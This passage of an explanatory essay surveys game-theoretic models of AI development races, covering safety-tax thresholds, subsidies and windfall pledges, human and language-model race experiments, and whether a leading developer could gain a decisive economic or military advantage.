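| **Always safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
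| **Always unsafe** | (1 − r)v | (1 − r)v/2 |

The factor v appears because an unsafe developer collects the prize sooner, which raises its earnings per round.

Developers that all work safely earn 1/2 each, and developers that all work unsafely earn (1 − r)v/2. The group does better working safely if

r > 1 − 1/v

Whether safe conduct spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, a lone safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than the reverse if safe conduct earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up each row of the table, that requires 1/2 to exceed 3(1 − r)v/2, or

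r > 1 − 1/(3v)

Both conditions match those that Han and colleagues derive. Between the two, safe work would be better for everyone, but unsafe work takes over.

| Speed gain from unsafe work | Risk above which the group does better safe | Risk above which safe conduct spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 9% | 70% |
| 50% | 33% | 78% |
| 100% | 50% | 83% |

When cutting corners saves almost no time, the left-hand threshold is close to zero, so even a tiny risk makes it a bad idea for the group. The right-hand threshold never falls below two thirds, however small the speed gain. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer gets the whole prize instead of half, even if it finishes only a moment earlier. Against an unsafe rival, it gets half the prize where a safe developer would get nothing. Added across the two cases, an unsafe developer's winnings are three times a safe developer's,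 so the risk of losing everything must be at least two thirds to cancel the advantage.

Solving the condition for v gives the largest tax that safe conduct can withstand. Safe development takes v times as long as unsafe development, and v must be below 1/(3(1 − r)). If unsafe work brings an 80% risk, safe development can take up to 67% longer and safe conduct will still spread. At a 90% risk, it can take up to about 3.3 times as long. At a risk of two thirds or less, safe conduct cannot withstand any tax. If safe development takes 50% longer, which is Yudkowsky's figure, safe conduct spreads only if the risk from unsafe work is above 78%.

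Imitation in a population of 100 is an odd description of a handful of AI companies that plan their strategies. Looking for Nash equilibria in the same table gives a lower threshold. If both developers work safely, neither gains by switching as long as r is above 1 − 1/(2v), which is 55% for a 10% speed gain. But both working unsafely is always an equilibrium too, because a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one. Safe work therefore survives in a weaker sense in this model, with each developer working safely because it expects the other to.

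More competitors raise the threshold for safe conduct to spread but don't change what is best for the group. With N developers, the condition becomes r > 1 − 1/(N × H × v), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For a 50% speed gain, the threshold is 94% with five developers, up from 78% with two. Even as the speed gain approaches zero, the threshold for five developers stays above 91%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to deprive every safe developer of the prize.

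Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so its threshold is the same as for a developer that is always safe. The threshold is also unchanged if the unsafe developer's disaster wipes out its rival's earnings too. A safe developer racing against an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues.

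### When income along the way matters more

Han and colleagues also consider a race of a million rounds, in which the same prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 a round, compared with an income of 4. The speed gain then does not affect which conduct is best for the group, and the cost of safe work matters again. If unsafe work is never detected, the group does better working safely once the risk exceeds 50%. With a 50% speed gain, always-safe conduct spreads once the risk exceeds about 64%. Conditionally safe conduct spreads at just 25%, because a rival that retaliates for most of a million rounds takes away most of what unsafe work would earn.

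In a long race, if others discover unsafe work half the time, the always-safe strategy spreads whatever the risk of a setback. Han and colleagues conclude that developers in a long race can be too cautious, and that policy might sometimes need to encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, and a setback in their model harms only the developers in the race, so the conclusion would not carry over to a disaster that harms everyone else.

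Whether developers treat a race as short depends partly on their beliefs. *To Regulate or Not*, the published version of the article, notes that belief in a race for supremacy can make the race real through its consequences, even if it wasn't real at first. A company that expects the decisive prize within a few rounds will behave as in the short race, even if the prize is distant.

### Partial cuts and lucky followers

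The two models seem to disagree about evenly matched rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, evenly matched teams drop all precautions if they know each other's capabilities. In Han and colleagues' model, safe conduct survives if the risk is above two thirds. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model can reduce its safety slightly, while a developer in Han and colleagues' race of many rounds must pick one rule for the whole race.

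If a developer could choose to work unsafely for only one round in a hundred, then under the game's rules it would run one hundredth of the full risk, finish slightly ahead of a safe rival and take the whole prize. The rival could reply with two unsafe rounds, and so on, until both were working unsafely almost all the time. Allowing this choice would remove the two-thirds floor, and safe conduct would fail at practically any risk, as it does for tied teams in the 2013 model. Later experiments with people and with language models, including *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), do let players choose round by round.

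The result for tied teams in turn depends on certainty about who finishes first. Roussel and colleagues replace that certainty with the logistic rule, using σ, their measure of technological uncertainty, in place of 1/κ. As σ approaches zero, the front-runner always wins, as in the 2013 model.

Adding the same kind of noise to the 2013 model changes the result for two tied teams. At enmity 1, each chooses a safety level of 2σ, up to a maximum of 1. If σ is 0.25, each does half of the full safety work, even though a team with a lead equal to the full tax would be favored 55 to 1. Tied teams drop their precautions entirely only when a slightly slower team would have no chance of winning.

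Luck has a similar effect on the race of many rounds. Suppose working 10% faster gives an unsafe developer only a 60% chance of beating a safe one. Safe conduct then spreads when the risk is above 26%, instead of 70%. If working 1% faster gives a 51% chance, the threshold is 3%.

### Known risks and fixed effort

Every team in these models knows how dangerous it is to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety as something a refined version could add. In their race with public capabilities, a follower that overrates its own safety would overtake sooner. With a lead of 0.3 at e = 0.5, a front-runner could normally choose a safety level of up to 0.6. If the follower believes its chance of success is 0.1 higher than it really is, the limit falls to 0.4. The limit can't fall below 0.3, because even the most overconfident follower can't overtake a front-runner whose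 safety level is no higher than its lead. Overconfidence can therefore reduce only the part of the tolerable tax that depends on the follower's restraint.

The assumption is harder to drop in the evolutionary model, where safe conduct spreads because developers observe that unsafe ones suffer setbacks and earn less on average. Companies can learn this way from product failures or security breaches, which happen often, but not about a catastrophe that happens once. Until it happens, the unsafe developers look like the successful ones to copy, and the risk doesn't affect which conduct spreads.

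The 2013 model also fixes effort. A team can't buy more capability, so every unit of safety reduces its lead, and it chooses one safety level for the entire project. A real company might work quickly at first and become far more careful once its leaders believe the next system could be dangerous. That would help safety if the company still had its lead. But a larger prize might prompt every competitor to spend more, erasing the lead before then.

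Han and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their model. They assume that the race always takes the same amount of work, though the discovery of unsafe conduct might damage public trust and delay the prize for everyone. They also assume that a single race leads to the goal, though general AI may require solving several problems, which developers could solve at different times. In that case, a developer that fell behind on one problem could still win overall.

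Their model also assumes a uniform population, in which any developer is equally likely to race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* repeats the game on networks, where developers compete only with those they are connected to. Giving every developer four or eight neighbours on a grid makes almost no difference. On networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe conduct becomes less common across almost all combinations of speed and risk. The paper concludes that regulators could influence the whole population through a small number of developers. A race among three or four leading companies that all compete directly with one another is closer to the uniform case, so this result gives little reason to expect safer conduct there.

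### Sharing the prize

The single prize is the assumption that policy could most easily change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge to the 2013 model. Before the race, every developer promises to give a fraction τ of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, since some of the winner's gains go to causes the loser also values. This has the same effect as multiplying the enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d is how bad developers consider the donations, on the same 0-to-1 scale as enmity.

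If developers pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. A front-runner that knows all the capabilities can then spend 1.6 times its lead on safety, instead of only the lead itself. At μ = 2, the chance of disaster with two teams falls from 42% to 28%. If developers pledge the entire prize, their effective enmity is zero, and total safety is an equilibrium however large the lead is. The pledge has no effect if developers consider the donations as bad as a disaster.

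The paper finds that developers often gain from joining the pledge, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. To stop some from holding back while others pledge, it suggests a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs. Enforcing the pledge is harder, because a developer that wins such a large prize may also gain enough power to obstruct the courts and keep the money.

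## Leaders, laggards and the size of the gap

A developer that is ahead can give up some of its lead to make its system safer, an option that a developer that is behind doesn't have. When all capabilities are public, the front-runner's safety level can be as high as its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. In the logistic race, a longer lead always makes a longer delay acceptable.

In the earlier example, safety work raises the chance of a safe victory from 80% to 95%, and losing is worth nothing. At κ = 1, a developer with a six-month lead would accept a delay of 4.3 months to do this work, while a rival six months behind would accept about five days. If the leader takes its full delay, the gap shrinks to 1.7 months and the follower's chance of winning rises from 0.25% to 16%, but the delay the follower would accept rises only to six days. In a looser contest, with κ at 0.075, the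 acceptable delays are much closer, at 5.2 months for the leader and 3.6 for the follower.

The follower's position is worse still if the safety standard is a fixed level of understanding that a developer must reach before deploying anything. The leader may be a few months short of that level, while the follower may be unable to reach it before the race ends. In that case, meeting the standard means giving up any chance of winning. Under the break-even formula, this is worthwhile only if s₀, the chance that a rushed victory is safe, is no higher than w, the value of losing. A follower whose rushed system has a 60% chance of being safe will therefore rush unless it values losing at 0.6 or more.

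### When the follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a new military or political technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. At the end of the period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster.

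Below level 3, a state runs a high risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build and a low risk if it deploys a version one level weaker. But more powerful versions are more likely to win. Stafford and colleagues cite a real example of this tradeoff, President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. The decision made it easier to stop an invasion quickly but made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

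In this model, a state incurs the alignment tax by deploying a weaker version or by waiting. A leader at level 2 can deploy a level-1 version that it understands well. A follower at level 1 has no weaker version to deploy, so its only safe option is to wait.

A win is worth 0, a loss −e and a disaster −1, where e is the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1. Losing is therefore always better than a disaster. Adding 1 to each payoff gives the scale used so far, on which losing is worth 1 − e.

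We can work out when the follower gambles in a simple case. Suppose that knowledge grows so slowly that both states can ignore it, and that the leader keeps deploying the level-1 version until the race ends. Each attempt with a level-1 version ends the race with probability a, through either a win or a disaster. The chance of disaster is r₁ if the leader makes the attempt and r₂ if the follower does, and r₂ is higher because the follower understands the technology less well. If the follower joins in, each state is equally likely to make the attempt that ends the race. The follower's own attempt costs it r₂, on average. The leader's attempt costs the follower r₁ for the chance of disaster and e(a − r₁) for the chance that the leader wins. The follower gambles if

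e(a − r₁) > r₂ − r₁

The left side is the harm the follower expects from the leader's success, and the right side is the extra risk of disaster the follower takes on by trying to win first.

In one example, Stafford and colleagues set the two risks at 1% and 11%. If a is 14%, the follower gambles when enmity is above 0.77. The table shows what happens at each level of enmity.

| Enmity | What the follower does | If the follower catches up |
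|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Waits for full mastery, as the leader does | The risk stays at zero |
| 0.14 to 0.77 | Waits until it catches up | The risk rises very slightly |
| Above 0.77 | Gambles on its level-1 version | The risk falls from 43% to 7% |

In the bottom row, half of all races end with an attempt by the leader and half with an attempt by the follower. The leader's attempts end in disaster one time in 14 and the follower's 11 times in 14, an average of 43%. Once the follower reaches level 2, it can get the same performance from a version it understands, so every attempt carries the lower risk. The follower is as hostile as before, but it no longer needs to take the larger risk to have an even chance.

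In the middle row, the follower would rather lose than gamble, so only the leader deploys. When the follower catches up, two states are deploying early instead of one, so the race is less likely to last until somebody masters the technology.

The follower's capability matters as much as its hostility. If its level-1 version ended the race only 11.5% of the time, the follower would gamble only when enmity was above 0.95, because nearly all of those endings would be disasters. At 11% or below, no follower in this model would gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare the situation to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is only somewhat behind can still win, though only by cheating.

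A dangerous follower also gives the leader a reason to sacrifice some safety, even if the leader doesn't care about winning. In the bottom row, a leader that waited for full mastery would leave the follower to end the race alone, with a 79% chance of disaster. The leader can cut that to 43% by deploying its own imperfect version first.

This result differs from that of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which tied teams with public capabilities drop all precautions because being slightly less safe than a rival guarantees a win. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a more powerful version only improves a state's odds, and the state must accept a large jump in risk to use it, so neck-and-neck rivals can still take some precautions. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise limits the claim to rivals that are highly adversarial and a follower that is close to the leader's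 level.

Stafford and colleagues found that the pattern also holds when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, when even level 3 carries some risk, and when there are more than two states. They caution that their results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, and real rivals may end up in a worse one. They also note that knowledge grows at a fixed rate in the model, so a state can't spend more to catch up. They think reducing enmity may work better than having other countries help a hostile follower catch up or help the leader pull so far ahead that the follower gives up, though the result might suggest either policy.

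### Safer technology and a riskier race

In the model, progress on safety can also reduce the tax that developers will accept. In another example, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster, and the most powerful version has a 22% risk. Both states wait while there is a gap between them, and they use only the weaker version if the follower catches up. The overall chance of disaster is about 4%.

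Now suppose researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16%. Both states then deploy it as soon as they can, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. In the break-even formula, the research has raised s₀, so the remaining safety work removes less risk and a developer will give up less to do it.

This reversal happens only near the point where the states change their behaviour. Once both are using the most powerful version, making it safer always helps. More hostile states reach that point at a higher risk, so safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back partial safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or focus on making a less powerful version safe enough to replace the dangerous one.

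### Paying one developer to pull ahead

If a larger lead lets a developer bear a larger alignment tax, a government could try to create such a lead. Jensen and colleagues studied this idea with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a government or cloud company can change the price each developer pays.

Let X_p be the computing power a developer spends on performance and X_s the amount it spends on safety. Its performance p and its safety s are

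p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how fast the results grow with computing power. Safety, s, is the odds against a disaster, so an s of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of safety.

The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable, and Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax. Suppose a developer doubles the performance of a system that is 80% safe and spends no more on safety. If θ is 0, the system stays 80% safe. If θ is 1, the odds that it is safe halve, which makes it 67% safe, and if θ is 2, it is 50% safe. A negative θ means that better systems are easier to make safe, or that customers will buy only safe ones, as may be true of self-driving cars. Unlike a delay in months, θ describes how quickly the cost of safety grows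 with capability.

When two identical developers pay the same price, cheaper computing power makes the outcome safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and computing power becomes cheap enough for each developer to quadruple its safety and performance budgets. Performance doubles, and so does the direct effect of the safety spending. At θ = 1, the extra difficulty of making a higher-performing system safe cancels that gain. At θ = 2, the difficulty outweighs the gain, and the odds of avoiding a disaster halve.

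Subsidizing only one developer's computing power has less intuitive effects. If the subsidy is large enough, the chance of a safe outcome rises towards 1, whatever the value of θ, because the other developer becomes practically unable to compete and the leader no longer needs to put its resources into performance. But unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely. The developer uses some of the cheaper computing power to build a more capable system, which is harder to make safe, while its rival is still close enough to compete.

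The large-subsidy result holds only if the prize stays the same size. If the leader also gains from having a better system or from having it sooner, it has a reason to keep spending on performance after its rival is out of contention. The leader of a real AI race would probably gain in both ways, so extra resources might improve safety less than the model implies.

When one developer is ahead because it is better at turning computing power into performance, the best choice of subsidy depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety gets as systems improve. If θ is high, a half-price subsidy is better given to the stronger developer than to the weaker one, because it relieves some of the pressure on the likely winner. At the highest values of θ plotted, no subsidy at all is best. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the weaker developer is better, because both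 developers are then willing to invest in safety and widening the gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners.

The value of a lead depends on whether a losing developer can still cause a disaster, and in the main version of the model it can. A lead lets the leader do more safety work on its own system but doesn't protect anyone from the follower's system. If the leader's system is 95% safe and the follower's is 60% safe, the chance that neither causes a disaster is only 57%.

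Subsidizing the more careful developer is not always the safer choice. When only the winner can cause a disaster, Jensen and colleagues find that this is reliably the safer choice only if one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does. If their views are closer, helping the careful developer can backfire because its rival responds by cutting corners. When the careful developer is instead the one that expects a disaster to be worse, it is often better to help the less careful one. The lead reduces that developer's reason to rush, while the careful one doesn't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

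Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, and did not prove them in general. Like Stafford and colleagues, they found that an intermediate gap can be more dangerous than a small or very large one. A policy that slightly extends a careful leader's lead could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if a much longer lead would make it safer.

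### A race between people

These models assume that developers calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports what people did in a simplified race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, 340 finished.

The researchers paired the participants and had each pair act as competing companies in a technology race. In every round, both companies chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Companies also earned a small amount each round. Two safe companies earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.

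The company with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Winners, including tied ones, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. That risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had played unsafely, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Companies that lost the race kept their small earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

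If r is the maximum risk and each player uses one choice throughout, the average earnings are as follows.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − r) | 68 × (1 − r) |

Unsafe play earns more against a safe rival when r is below 1 − 59/121.6 = 0.515, and against an unsafe rival when r is below 1 − 5.4/68 = 0.921. Below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both to play unsafely, and above 0.921 it is for both to play safely. Between the two, either outcome is an equilibrium. The 10% group was therefore in the unsafe region, and the 60% and 90% groups were in the middle.

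Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their appetite for risk would affect how often they played unsafely. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants made unsafe choices 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing some early results.

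The cut-offs are one possible explanation, since moving from 10% to 60% crosses the lower one and moving from 60% to 90% crosses neither. But they apply only to players who never change their behaviour. When the researchers also allowed players to copy their rival's last move, always playing safely was no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A player could play unsafely in the first round, then copy a safe rival, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race, even with a maximum risk of 90%, it would face only a 10% chance of a setback. Partial cuts create the same weakness in the race of many rounds.

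With copying allowed, the equilibria at 10% and 60% are unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safely and then copy. A player who does this against an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and loses, but it keeps about 17 units in a nine-round race, compared with an average of 6.8 if it matched the rival from the start. Losing is worth more than an unsafe victory, and in that case, under the break-even formula, safety is worth any fall in the chance of winning.

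People did not make that switch. In an evolutionary version of the theory in which success strongly influences which behaviour spreads, unsafe play falls from 98% at 60% risk to about 2% at 90% risk. The evolutionary model fits the real choices only if success has very little influence and players often try something else.

The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, came from analyses that were not planned in advance. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a participant was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for the participant's first choice, and not significant when it did not (p = 0.11). Among participants who had just chosen unsafely, the estimates pointed the other way, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose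 unsafely again.

The rival's last move predicted participants' choices more reliably. The odds that a participant would play unsafely nearly doubled when the rival had just done so (p = 0.002). This is better evidence for imitation or retaliation than for special recklessness among people who are losing. Still, all the factors together explained only a small part of the variation in choices.

Participants usually fell behind by playing safely against someone who did not, so trailing and leading players already differed before their next decision. To separate the effect of being behind from the effect of how a player got there, researchers would have to give some players a head start at random.

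### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* tested language models on the same game and compared them with the 340 people who had finished it. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafely 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models tested ranged from 73% to 83%.

The models were also more uniform than the people. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and the human participants produced all of them. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, both starting with a round in which both players chose safely. GPT-5-nano produced 95% of its sequences in three patterns. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but more than half of its sequences fitted none of the common patterns, so a similar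 average is little evidence of whether a model would respond to a race as people do.

Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk more strongly than people did. It chose unsafely in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is much closer to the theory than the human result, where the rate of unsafe choices fell by only about eight percentage points. For people, the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of the next choice. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players.

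In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last. This matches the idea that followers take more risks. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, with rates of 63% for leaders and 50% for players in last place. The researchers suspect this is because unsafe moves put players in the lead, so the leaders were those already playing unsafely. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made hardly any difference.

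Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. The models' choices therefore depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and the 17% and 83% figures describe particular models under particular instructions.

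It is also unclear how well the models could follow the game. The researchers tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but the researchers did not test them.

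### What a £2 prize can show

The experiments' biggest limitation for estimating the tolerable tax is that they tested only one. An unsafe choice was always 50% faster than a safe one. The results show how often people accepted that tax at three levels of risk, but not how large a tax they would have accepted. If safe development had been only 5% slower, the same people might have chosen it far more often, or they might have responded to their rivals in the same way.

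The game was close to a pure winner-take-all race. The winner's prize was 100 units, a loser kept between about 5 and 17, and a player who suffered a setback got nothing. Even so, people chose safely in more than a third of rounds. This doesn't establish that a large tax can survive such a race, because someone clicking at random would choose safely half the time, and with £2 at stake some participants may not have thought hard about the decision. Their choices were linked to the rival's last move, so they were not all clicking at random, but that doesn't show how large a tax they would have accepted if the stakes were higher.

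A setback in the game harmed only the player who had taken the risk. An AI catastrophe could harm people who never joined the race, and the experiment can't show how decision-makers would weigh that. Some might be more careful because other people would suffer, and some might be less careful because they would bear only part of the harm. Participants also knew the exact risk and could see their rival's progress and last move after every round, which is far more than a company or government usually knows.

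Companies and states also decide differently from individuals in an online experiment. They have months to plan, staff who can object and advisers who can work out the consequences. That might make them respond more to the level of risk than the participants did, as the equilibrium predicts. They would then act less safely than the participants when the risk is low and more safely when it is high. Pressure from investors or voters could push them in either direction, but neither experiment tested its effect.

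The experiments are more useful for checking the models' assumptions. Theories that predict a sharp switch to safe conduct at a particular level of risk predicted people's behavior poorly, so there is reason to distrust exact thresholds such as the 0.77 in the example based on the model by Stafford and colleagues. That model's central prediction, that a capable follower gambles and a hopeless one gives up, remains untested. The main analysis of the human experiment estimated one average effect for each step behind, so it could not have found a point at which followers stop trying. A better test would give some players head starts of different sizes, vary how much slower safe development is, and let a setback wipe out the rival's earnings as well.

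## Does the first developer really take everything?

The rules of the experiments gave the winner the whole prize, but no rule does that in a real AI race. The first developer takes everything only if its lead grows once AI systems do AI research, it turns that lead into economic or military power before rivals copy, steal or sabotage its work, and that power lasts.

Some people building AI find this plausible. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones.

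### Whether a lead grows

In the classic argument, associated with Yudkowsky and with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single project's AI improves itself so quickly that nobody else can keep up. Critics answer that one project is unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could still pull far enough ahead. It accepts Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster.

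Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead. He thought technology projects often had leads of that size, and he put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

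In his model, a project can use every published idea plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it finds new ones slightly faster than any single rival. It can therefore pull ahead without outperforming all its rivals combined.

Kokotajlo retracted this argument in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between the cars grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If most progress comes from published ideas, the lead in time shrinks. For example, if a follower would need a year to match the leader's secrets at today's pace, it would need only about five weeks once everyone worked ten times faster.

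Faster progress can shorten the lead a developer needs as much as the lead it has, so the two effects can cancel. If the necessary lead falls from 30 years to three while the actual lead falls from a year to five weeks, the leader still has only about a thirtieth of the lead it needs. A general speed-up therefore doesn't produce a single winner. The leader's AI has to speed up the leader's research more than its rivals' research. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

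In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly AI speeds up AI research and asked whether the feedback is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if developers add no more people or computing power.

Their answer depends on three quantities. The first is how much better algorithms get when research effort grows. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which implies that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. The second is how much capability better algorithms add. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and estimated that a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points. The third is how much each extra point increases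 research effort. If a point adds about 15%, the extra research produces roughly one more point, so progress can sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the actual productivity gain is about 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% a point. At that rate, each extra point leads to only a little over half a point more, so the gains die out. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the feedback even further below the threshold.

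They also think the return per point is rising, and they call the calculation very rough. The threshold may be higher than 15%, because they assumed that AI still makes up only a small share of research spending. If total research effort now quadruples each year while efficiency still triples, the threshold is about 19%. In a note for METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, two of the co-authors said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but adds that AI that can build its own successor without human help does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

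The threshold also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks when two developers have the same fixed resources. If the feedback is below the threshold, the developer with better algorithms improves by a smaller percentage each month, so the follower closes the gap in percentage terms. Above the threshold, the gap widens. Even below it, a leader can pull ahead by buying more computing power than its rivals, but its lead then depends on money as well as on being first.

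Even a real acceleration could be short, because AI research needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive. Progress could also stall if AI can improve only part of the process. If training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost roughly halves and then stops falling until somebody improves the other step. The leader would reach that limit first, which would give the follower time to catch up.

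### Turning a better model into power

A developer could be far ahead in AI research yet gain little power elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and slower progress in messier work. They also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power.

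In Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War to argue that a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be militarily decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's.

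Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could be decisive. For six months to be worth as much as the coalition's 25-year lead in the Gulf War, military technology would have to advance 50 times faster than normal. The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained people to use them, while an AI developer would start with designs. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to close that gap eventually. Before then, he thought the leader might win through hacking, small swarms of drones or new biological weapons, which need much less manufacturing. His case for a lead of months depends on those faster methods working.

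A leader might also win through economic growth alone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, considers a period in which economic growth keeps speeding up. It concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so. The analysis sets aside whether other countries would use military force to stop the leader.

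Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, with one a year behind the other. The leader's output divided by the follower's then equals the leader's growth factor over the past year. To produce 99% of their combined output, the leader must have grown 99-fold in that year, which means doubling about every eight weeks. With a three-year lead, it would have to double about every five and a half months. Aschenbrenner suggested growth of tens of percent a year. At 30%, a two-year lead would make the leader's economy only 1.7 times as large as the follower's. To dominate at that growth rate, the leader would have to keep its rival from following the same path.

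Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled two economic blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. One bloc gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, and the other can either catch up or fall further behind. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions about how strongly each advantage strengthens the others.

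In Sytsma's simulations, the follower caught up 20% to 24% of the time, and the length of the head start made little difference. When capital moved quickly between uses, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one. Sytsma drew his assumptions evenly from wide ranges, and some of them have no real precedent, so these percentages are not forecasts. He also assumed that AI can fully replace human labor and that developers can deploy it reliably and keep control of it.

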